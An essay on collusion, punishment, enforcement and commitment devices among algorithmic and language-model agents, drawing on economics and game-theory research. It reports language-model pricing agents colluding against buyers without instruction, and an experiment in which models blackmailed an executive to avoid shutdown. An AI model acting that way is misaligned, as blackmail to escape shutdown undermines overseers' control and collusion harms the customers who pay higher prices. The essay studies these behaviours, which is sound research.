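In a simulation, researchers can see every price and every rule the sellers follow. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table of estimated profits for each price in each situation. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. In the main version, the programs chose from 15 prices and stored both sellers' prices from the previous period. They couldn't send messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

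The programs ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Calvano and his co-authors read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Economists often reserve the word collusion for high prices that sellers sustain this way, since high prices alone could result from a mistake.

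Two checks supported this reading. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made little extra profit. Programs that put less weight on future profits also colluded less. With a discount factor of 0.95, programs captured more than 80 per cent of the possible gain, but this fell to 16 per cent at 0.35. The theory predicts such a decline, but not the slight rise in the gain at still lower discount factors.

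Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and again found high prices. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of them. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still lowered its price in 960 pairs, in much the same way. A seller that wanted to protect a cartel would have little reason to respond to a price rise by cutting its own price.

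They found a simpler explanation for the return to high prices. Once learning stops, the last pair of prices determines the next pair, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same price or cycle of prices. Those programs went back to it after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable strategy against each trained program. On average, switching to it would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent. The programs had missed this because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion. Its firms keep prices high because they never learn how much they could gain by undercutting. Economists call such collusion spurious, to distinguish it from genuine collusion, in which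 rewards and punishments sustain high prices.

The two sides disagree about more than wording. In one typical setting, Calvano and his co-authors found that both programs played a best response along their usual price path in about half of all sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in which both programs played a best response. They think the earlier test considered only single departures from the programs' strategy, whereas theirs allowed a seller to plan a series of them. They also trained their programs for a fixed time, but when they used the original stopping rule on five pairs, the average gain from the best strategy was still 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, and applying their test to the original strategies would be more convincing.

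Buyers pay the high price either way, but the best remedy depends on the explanation. Rules that slow sellers' reactions should weaken a cartel that relies on quick punishment, but they may do less about programs that have never learned that undercutting is profitable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with one from a different training run, the average price fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent. This suggests that changing sellers' partners could lower prices. But Calvano and colleagues had found that programs that kept learning partly restored high prices after tens of thousands of further periods.

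If collusion among these programs is mostly spurious, it is weak evidence that monitoring and punishment replace one failure with another. The high prices may also be partly due to the simplicity of the market. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the programs choose from 200 prices instead of 15 with the same amount of training, the average price fell to 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly level.

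Language models do not need such long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first circulated in 2024), had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like the one Calvano and his co-authors used. The agents saw past prices and sales and could leave notes for themselves, but they could not talk to each other. Within a few hundred periods, they were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of their instructions, which never mentioned collusion, changed prices a lot. The agents' notes often showed concern about starting a price war, so the expectation of punishment probably helped keep prices high. These agents may be closer to genuine colluders than the Q-learning programs, although a model's notes do not always reflect its reasons for acting.

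Agents may also divide up a market instead of raising prices. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents, without being told to, split products between them or competed less.

### Who gets punished

A price war hurts every seller, including those who kept to the agreement. Groups often prefer to punish only the offender. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) tested this with 240 students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common fund. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so it cost the giver 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. Each student would end up with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed anything.

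In some rounds, students could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. The groups changed every round so that the same people never met twice, so students could not benefit later from punishing someone. They punished low contributors anyway. About three-quarters of students contributed at least 15 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it.

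Punishment initially lowers the group's earnings. Suppose three members contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If the three then spend 3 tokens each on punishment, the free rider loses 27, leaving it with 17, less than the 32 it would have earned under full cooperation. The punishers and the free rider together lose 36 tokens. If the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round than it did before the punishment and recovers the loss in three rounds.

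*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in both, but clearly raised earnings only in the longer game. Over time, the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep contributions up, and people rarely had to carry it out. A short experiment can therefore make punishment look more wasteful than it would be in a lasting group.

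These rules also allow players to punish contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a ten-round version with fixed groups in 16 cities. People punished free riders in every city, but in some cities they also often punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Athens and Muscat. Some of it may have been revenge by people who had been punished for giving too little.

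Where people often punished high contributors, punishment did little to increase cooperation. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Before deductions for punishment, each person earned about 30.8 tokens per round in Boston and 23.4 in Athens. Athens groups then lost more of their earnings to punishment than Boston groups did. The participants were mostly students, so the results are weak evidence about whole countries. But they show that the same rules can produce very different outcomes depending on what people think punishment is for.

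Retaliation was harder in these experiments than it often is in life, because members couldn't see who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, added a stage in which people could punish those who had punished them. People retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and contributions fell over time. The groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish. Free riding returned and retaliation was added to it, so strictly speaking one failure did not replace the other.

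When punishment reduces free riding but people also use it against contributors, the new harm meets all three conditions for a displaced failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly argues that social norms among AI agents cannot work without sanctions, but that agents able to impose sanctions can also use them for coercion and extortion.

### Sanctions among language-model agents

Experiments have begun to test whether language models use punishment well. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which each could give away some of its resources and the recipient got twice that amount. Agents that did well passed on their strategies to the next generation. They then let agents give up some of their own resources to reduce another's. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which already cooperated most, did even better with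 this option, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not benefit from it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models choose, in each round, between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents then decided how much to contribute to their group's common fund, and those in the group with sanctions could spend their own resources to reward or punish others. Some models built up and sustained high cooperation, while in others cooperation declined or fluctuated. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did surprisingly badly. This may be because reasoning made them better at spotting that they could gain by free riding and by leaving others to spend resources on punishment.

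All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may behave differently. Still, the experiments suggest that a punishment option is not enough on its own, and that a group's results depend on which models are in it. Neither study gives much evidence about feuds between agents, since neither focused on retaliation against punishers.

### A single enforcer

One answer to these problems is to move punishment from the members to a central enforcer, such as a court, a regulator or a monitoring program. Members pay for the enforcer in advance, so they can't leave the burden of punishing to whoever is most indignant. The enforcer can also apply the same rule to everyone, and a free rider can't easily retaliate against it. Hammond and colleagues list both incentives that agents give one another and incentives from a common pool as possible responses to conflict between AI agents.

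The framework that Pierucci and colleagues proposed for AI agents relies on central enforcement of this kind. A related study, *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026), tested it on language models that chose how much to produce in a simulated market. Without intervention, half of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program looked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, the number fell to 5 of 90 runs. The program protected buyers from the sellers. The researchers controlled it and did not test what happens when the agents try to influence it.

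Real enforcers may face bribes and pressure. *Corrupting Cooperation and How Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) reports a public goods game in which one player could punish the rest. Contributions fell when the others could also offer that player bribes. A free rider would have to bribe several people when the group shares the power to punish, but only one when a central enforcer holds it.

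An enforcer can also serve a cartel from the start. Clark and Ershov point out that if competitors all buy pricing software from the same company, that company may collect data from each of them and help coordinate their prices. By 2023, tenants had brought more than 20 lawsuits accusing RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, of helping landlords coordinate in this way. Such a company could solve the same problems for sellers that a regulator solves for a fishery, since it can see what every seller does, so they don't have to trust one another's reports.

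Even an honest enforcer makes mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose it fines a defector with probability *p* and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability *e*. For a fine *F* to deter a player from defecting on a cooperator, (*p* − *e*)*F* must be at least 2. If *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, a fine of 2.5 is enough, and each cooperator loses an average of 0.25 a round to mistaken fines. If *p* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.4, the fine must be 10, and each cooperator loses an average of 4 a round. That leaves each with an average of −1, which is worse than the 1 they would get if both defected with no enforcer. These figures assume that the fines are not returned to the players. Returning them would reduce the loss, but a wrongly fined player could still end up worse off than a defector who escaped the fine.

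A faulty central rule affects everyone in a group at once, whereas a mistake by one member usually affects only a few others. The Danish Competition Council was neither corrupt nor careless, but it acted on a mistaken belief about transparency and changed prices in several local markets.

A group that relies on a single enforcer is also vulnerable if that enforcer stops working. Members may have stopped monitoring one another, in which case cheating goes unnoticed until the enforcer returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation with a detection lag of up to six rounds. If they know that the enforcer will be absent for seven rounds, each gains by defecting immediately, even if the enforcer will discover the defection when it returns.

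## Commitment devices: from unreliable promises to credible threats

Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate without an enforcer if each can bind itself in advance. A commitment device binds an agent to a later action, or to a rule for choosing one, in a way that others can verify. If one player promises to cooperate unconditionally, the other still gains by defecting, so the promise has to depend on what the other player does.

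However, conditional promises can be circular. If each player has to copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, and the rules don't determine which will happen. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. The paper avoids the problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of their move.

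One such rule is "cooperate if the other player has adopted this same rule, and otherwise defect". If both players adopt it, each gets 3. If one switches to a different rule, the other defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. The device raises both payoffs from 1 to 3, and nobody has to watch or punish anyone afterwards.

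### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how computer programs could follow this rule. Each player submits a program that chooses a move, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

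Comparing texts is a fragile test. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, if one player writes a program in C++ and the other writes one in Python, the two programs will defect against each other.

A sturdier program checks what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one from earlier work by Critch and colleagues, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs proof of what the other will do. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if a system can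 prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. The programs' code guarantees that a short enough proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, so such a proof exists.

Programs can also simulate each other. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the earlier programs of this kind can sustain fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's programs. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the simulations may never end.

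Real agents seldom have complete information about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information increased cooperation both in the equilibria that could be sustained and when successful programs spread through a population.

Access to the code may not be enough for large neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their internal workings. A machine may also fail to do what its program outputs. Clifton's research agenda gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons. Each may verify that the other's program outputs "cooperate" without knowing whether the other robot will press the matching button.

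### The same device in a threat game

Suppose a target owns 100 units, and a threatener demands 40 of them. If the target refuses, the threatener can do damage that makes the target lose 60 units and the threatener lose 10.

| Outcome | Target has | Threatener gains |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | 60 | 40 |
| Target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Target refuses and the threatener does the damage | 40 | −10 |

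Without commitment, the threat is not credible. If the target refused, the threatener would lose 10 units by doing the damage and gain nothing. A target that foresees this will refuse and keep its 100 units.

Now suppose the threatener can submit a program that does the damage unless the target pays, and the target can read the program. Paying leaves the target with 60 and refusing leaves it with 40, so it pays. The threatener gains 40 without bearing the cost of 10. The target doesn't need to be certain that the threatener has bound itself. If it thinks the probability of this is *b*, its expected payoff from refusing is 100 − 60*b*, so it pays whenever *b* is above 2/3.

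If the target has also bound itself to refuse, the threatener carries out the threat and ends up with −10 units, while the target has 40. Together they have 30 instead of 100. The threatener would have done better by making no threat, and the target would have done better by paying.

In the example, a successful threat moves 40 units from one agent to the other without destroying anything. This understates the harm, because the example leaves out what threateners spend on weapons, what targets spend on protection, and how threats affect targets' willingness to acquire anything worth taking.

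Threats can be credible without a commitment device. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda mentions agents that build a reputation by repeatedly doing what they said they would. It also notes that people often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rejecting the money is like carrying out a threat that also hurts the threatener. A threatener with a reputation for carrying out threats may therefore get the 40 units even without the device, in which case the device has not replaced one failure with another.

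### Promises and threats

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied commitment in the 1950s and 1960s, pointed out that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose promise persuades the other to cooperate has to give up the 5 it could have got by defecting. In the threat game, the threatener loses nothing if the target gives in. A player who makes ten promises has to keep all ten, but a threatener that expects ten targets to give in can make the same demand of each and collect 400 units without giving anything up.

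The rule that sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma contains both a promise to cooperate with a player who adopts the rule and a threat to defect against anyone else. A player would defect anyway, so the device is needed only to make the promise believable. In the threat game, the device is needed only for the threat. The threatener also promises not to harm a target that pays, but it has no reason to break that promise because doing the damage would lower its payoff by 10.

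It can be hard to tell a promise from a threat by its wording. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's. Suppose two shops charge 100, and both make this promise. If one cuts its price to 90, the other's price falls to 90 at once, so the first shop wins no customers and earns less on each sale. Neither shop therefore has a reason to cut its price. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such guarantees can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. The promise to customers also works as a threat to rivals, and customers pay more as a result.

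### What the folk theorems prove

A folk theorem shows that a game has a very wide range of equilibria. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, but Tennenholtz proved one for programs in games played once. He showed that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players' strategies can produce it and it gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible.

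The proof generalises the Prisoner's Dilemma program. All the players submit the same text, which lists what each should do and how the others should punish anyone who submits something else. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to its threat point.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. It also covers outcomes where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, so that the first gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 4.2. The exploited player cannot do better by submitting another program, because the other player's program would then defect and leave it with at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, because neither player gains by switching when both programs always defect.

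The range is just as wide in the threat game. Suppose the threatener can do the damage whether or not the target pays. The target's threat point is then 40 and the threatener's is 0. In one equilibrium the target keeps everything, and in another it pays the 40 units. In a third, the target pays and the threatener still does the damage 30 per cent of the time, leaving the target with 42 and the threatener with 37. Both would be better off without the damage, but either would do worse by changing its program alone.

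The outcome in which the target refuses and suffers the damage is not an equilibrium, because the threatener gets −10 and could have had 0. It can still happen if the two agents submit programs from different equilibria. The target may choose its program from the equilibrium in which it keeps everything, while the threatener chooses its program from the one in which it gets paid.

Kalai and colleagues proved a more complete theorem for two players, who remain free to play without committing. It also covers outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if they both fight. If only one backs down, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both back down, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who backs down would give each an average of 5. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both back down, and the most each can average,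 if both are to get the same, is 3.125. In the proof, each player's device includes a number between 0 and 1, and the digits after the decimal point in the sum of the two numbers settle the lottery. Neither player can bias the result if the other picks its number at random.

These theorems show that commitment can make cooperation an equilibrium even if the players never meet again. But they do not show whether players with commitment devices will cooperate or extort each other, because they assign no probabilities to the different equilibria. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players still have to coordinate. They compare the problem to that of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand would help them pick a contract, but it would not remove their disagreement over the price.

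The basic theorems also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents with private information by adding devices that let an agent reveal what it knows only if the other does the same. It also gives conditions under which the agents can then reach an efficient outcome. Without such devices, a target that doesn't know how much damage a threatener can do may refuse a demand it would have met had it known, or give in to avoid damage that the threatener could not have done.

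### Extortion by a fixed strategy

Agents in a repeated game can extort each other without reading any code. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that fix the relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs. They used the same payoffs as the examples here (5, 3, 1 and 0). An extorter chooses a factor, written χ, and its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then χ times the opponent's gain:

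extorter's payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1)

The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. With a factor of 3, one version of the strategy works as follows.

| What happened in the last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

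If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 in the long run and defects in the other 4. The opponent gets 3 when the extorter cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The extorter's gain of 2.73 over mutual defection is three times the opponent's gain of 0.91.

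If the opponent always defected in protest, both players would get 1. Cooperating fully gives the opponent the highest payoff it can get against this strategy, so a player that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will learn to cooperate. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage against an extorter that looks back only one round. As the factor increases, the extorter's best payoff approaches 4.33 and the opponent's approaches 1, which leaves the opponent almost no reason to cooperate.

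The extorter's power comes from being unwilling to change its strategy. If the opponent thinks the extorter might change, Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game. The opponent can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of getting a lower extortion factor. But if the extorter's strategy is fixed, refusing achieves nothing. The fixed strategy plays the same role here as the program in the threat game.

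The same mathematics can support a fair agreement. Related strategies let each player set the other's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press described a "treaty" in which two informed players set each other's payoff to 3. If one player breaks the treaty by setting a lower payoff, the other lowers that player's payoff by the same amount for the same length of time. A player who understands these strategies can choose between the treaty and extortion, and will probably prefer extortion if the other player doesn't understand them.

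### Whether extorters last

Extortion works less well when successful strategies spread, because extorters then meet each other more often. Two extorters of Press and Dyson's kind end up defecting in every round, since neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection, and each then gets a payoff of 1 per round.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) tested a related coercive strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. They matched it against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The coercive strategy averages about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two coercive players hold each other to 2. In simulated populations, Pavlov drove out the coercive strategy from every starting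 mix they tried.

Other simulations point to fairer strategies too. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) found that extorters fail except in very small populations, and that selection replaces them with generous strategies, which accept a lower payoff than their opponent's when cooperation is incomplete. Such results depend on which strategies take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies for *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), and no strategy did well in all of them.

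Extorters can do better if they recognise each other. Adami and Hintze calculated what would happen if players of their coercive strategy carried a tag, cooperated with others who had it and coerced everyone else. Against players who always defect, the tagged players would take over once they made up more than a fifth of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to copy the tag.

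Tags would be harder to copy if players could read each other's programs. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and an extorter could use the same test to spare its own kind while demanding more from everyone else. The ability to read programs, which lets strangers cooperate, could then remove the main weakness of extortion. Neither paper tests this combination, so it remains a conjecture.

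Evolution is also a poor guide when one side doesn't face competition. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones. People eventually cooperated about as often with both, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may be more willing to tolerate an unfair opponent if they think it can't be shamed or persuaded. A company could run such a program against many customers without its copies ever playing each other.

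### Automated retaliation

Nuclear deterrence faces the same problem as the threat game. A state may threaten to destroy any country that attacks it, but once the missiles have landed, retaliation won't save its cities, so an attacker may doubt the threat. A system that retaliates automatically removes that doubt. The Soviet Union is thought to have built such a system, often called "Dead Hand", during the Cold War. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes Soviet control systems that sensors alone could presumably trigger, with minimal human intervention. Accounts differ on how much the system left to human officers, so it is safer to treat it as partly automated.

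This threat protects the state that makes it. The state demands only that others do not attack, and if the threat works, nobody loses anything. But the device works whether or not the demand is reasonable. A state that could prove its missiles would launch automatically if a neighbour kept a disputed province would put the same kind of pressure on that neighbour.

A commitment also deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union told outsiders little about its system. A secret system could still have had some value, because leaders who are sure their side will retaliate have less reason to launch at the first warning.

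When a commitment device is automated, the outcome depends on the accuracy of its sensors. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rockets. The officer on duty judged the alarm false. That was a separate warning system, but a fully automatic device could not have corrected this kind of mistake.

Errors cause accidental harm and also weaken the threat. In the threat game, suppose a device always punishes refusal but also does the damage with probability *e* after the target has paid. The target then keeps an average of 60 − 60*e* if it pays and 40 if it refuses. It still pays when *e* is 0.1, keeping 54 on average, but does better by refusing when *e* is above 1/3. Errors weaken deterrence in the same way, because a country that expects to be hit by mistake gains less by keeping the peace.

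### Threats involving language models

Some language models make threats without being told to. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's e-mail. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the experiment does not show how often models would make such threats in ordinary use. The threat was believable without a commitment device because sending an e-mail takes a model very little effort.

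Models also respond to threats, such as those the regulator and the chief executive made to the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' metals market. The sellers could not verify either threat, so a commitment device might have changed which one they took more seriously.

None of these models could bind themselves, so the experiments do not show whether a commitment device would lead to more threats or more cooperation. Such a device might also make cartels more reliable. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have bound itself to the minimum price it proposed in the vending-machine simulation, its rivals could have trusted it, and customers would have paid the higher price.

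### Commitments that protect the target

Targets can also use commitment devices to defend themselves. If a target visibly binds itself to refuse before the threatener acts, the threatener can expect −10 from making a threat and 0 from leaving the target alone. It therefore makes no threat, and the target keeps its 100 units. On this view, better commitment devices need not favour extortion.

The defence depends on whether the threatener can see which targets have bound themselves to refuse. Suppose it faces many targets and can't tell which are bound. If a share *r* of them are, a bound threatener expects 40(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 40 − 50*r*, from each target, so making threats is profitable until *r* reaches 80 per cent. At 70 per cent, the threatener still gains an average of 5 per target. The targets that refuse keep 40 and those that pay keep 60, for an average of 46. If all of them had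 paid, each would have kept 60. Above 80 per cent, threats stop and everyone keeps 100.

Refusal therefore becomes a social dilemma among the targets when commitments are hidden. Each target would rather pay if threatened and leave it to the others to make threats unprofitable. Making commitments visible solves this because the threatener can avoid the targets that will refuse, so each of those targets gets the full benefit of its own commitment. This still requires the target to commit first and the threatener to check for that commitment before making its own. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the threatened damage occurs.

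Standing firm can also work in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. This works only if the extorter can learn, since a strategy that never changes can't respond to resistance. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorters are also harder to discipline when they earn something extra for being more competitive.

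A firm that binds itself never to pay under threat would also refuse a supplier who threatened to sue over an unpaid bill. To avoid this, the firm has to commit to refusing only extortion, but the two sides may disagree about whether a particular threat is extortion or a legitimate claim.

### Allowing only some commitments

Another proposal is to make promises binding while refusing to enforce threats. Legal systems already do something like this. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a kidnapper could hardly get an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if no ransom were paid. The post also suggests that a central system for verifying AI agents' commitments could refuse to verify extortionate ones, and that most agents should favour this because extortion reduces the total they can expect to gain.

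Kalai and colleagues raise the possibility of designing sets of commitment devices that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. Their example of a divorce comes close. The husband and wife face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or no lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the other options, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate. No available lawyer can commit to an unequal split, so extortion is impossible. But mutual aggression is still an equilibrium, because a spouse who faces a tough lawyer gains nothing by being flexible.

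The difference between promises and threats suggests a more general rule, which would allow a commitment only if the agent would want to carry out its penalty anyway. This rule permits the cooperative program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose penalty is defection. It forbids the program in the threat game, whose penalty lowers the threatener's own payoff by 10 for no gain. But it would also forbid automatic nuclear retaliation and any commitment to spend resources on punishing free riders. Outcomes that depend on such punishments, which hurt the punisher too, would no longer be possible, including some good ones.

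A threatener might also get around the rule by delegating. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how a company can change its response to threats by hiring a manager who is responsible for staying in the market rather than for profits. A threatener could likewise appoint an agent that receives a bonus of 15 for doing the damage. That agent would want to carry out the threat, so its commitment would pass the test. The rule would need to account for why the agent was given those incentives.

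Enforcement may be easier for complicated commitments than for crude ones. An agent that wants others to trust its promise can invite them to inspect it, and they have a reason to take part. The target of a threat has much less reason to help verify it, and may do better by refusing to look. Promises therefore have an advantage when verification takes work from both sides. A bomb on a timer needs no such cooperation, because anyone can understand it at a glance. Simple automatic devices like this can back a destructive threat but are poorly suited to the details of a trade agreement, so a system that certifies complex contracts may have little control over the most dangerous commitments.

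## Commitment races: what happens when both sides can bind themselves

In the threat game, the target and the threatener each do better by committing first, provided the other finds out in time. Each side therefore gains by binding itself before it knows what the other has done, which creates a commitment race. Such a race can also start without a threat of harm. If two firms planning a joint venture each bind themselves to take 60 per cent of the profits, neither can sign a contract the other could accept.

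### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems might fall into such races. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone deliberately makes refusing worse for it than giving in, it gives in unless that would invite too many further demands. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.

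Such an agent adapts to any commitment it learns of. In Chicken, for example, a driver who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel will swerve. Every agent therefore wants others to adapt to its commitments rather than having to adapt to theirs.

An agent that has just begun to consider bargaining knows little about the other agents or which commitments are wise, so it would normally learn more before committing itself. But it may learn that another agent has already committed itself, and then it would have to adapt. Kokotajlo concludes that agents will weigh these considerations and bind themselves much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the prize grow, or stopping and taking the larger share. They would do best together by passing for a long time, but each wants to stop just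 before the other does.

Agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments may make incompatible ones. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each alter their own code so that they will punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

In this argument, committing first means committing before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of the date. Suppose one agent binds itself in March and another, unaware of this, binds itself in June. The June commitment is not a response to the March one, so the two can clash as if the agents had acted simultaneously. An agent can even give way to a commitment that doesn't exist yet. It might read another's program on Monday, correctly predict that the other will bind itself on Friday, and give way on Tuesday, so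 skill at predicting others can be a disadvantage.

Kokotajlo described these claims as "weakly held" and was not certain the problem was a big one. In a note added in September 2020, he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about.

### A game of committing or waiting

A simple game shows how much agents could lose in a commitment race. Two agents have 100 units to divide. Without knowing the other's choice, each either commits to demanding *d* units, where *d* is more than 50, or waits. If both wait, they split the units evenly. If only one commits, it gets *d* and the other gets the remaining 100 − *d*. If both commit, they get nothing.

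| One agent's payoff | The other commits | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| This agent commits | 0 | *d* |
| This agent waits | 100 − *d* | 50 |

If the other agent is sure to wait, committing to 60 brings 60 instead of 50, so both waiting is not an equilibrium. If the other is sure to commit, waiting brings 40 instead of nothing, so both committing is not an equilibrium either. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits with the same probability *p*, and committing and waiting pay the same on average:

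(1 − *p*)*d* = *p*(100 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)50

This gives *p* = (*d* − 50)/50.

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of conflict | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Without the device, each agent would get 50. With it, they lose little when the demand is modest, but most of what they had to divide when the demand is large.

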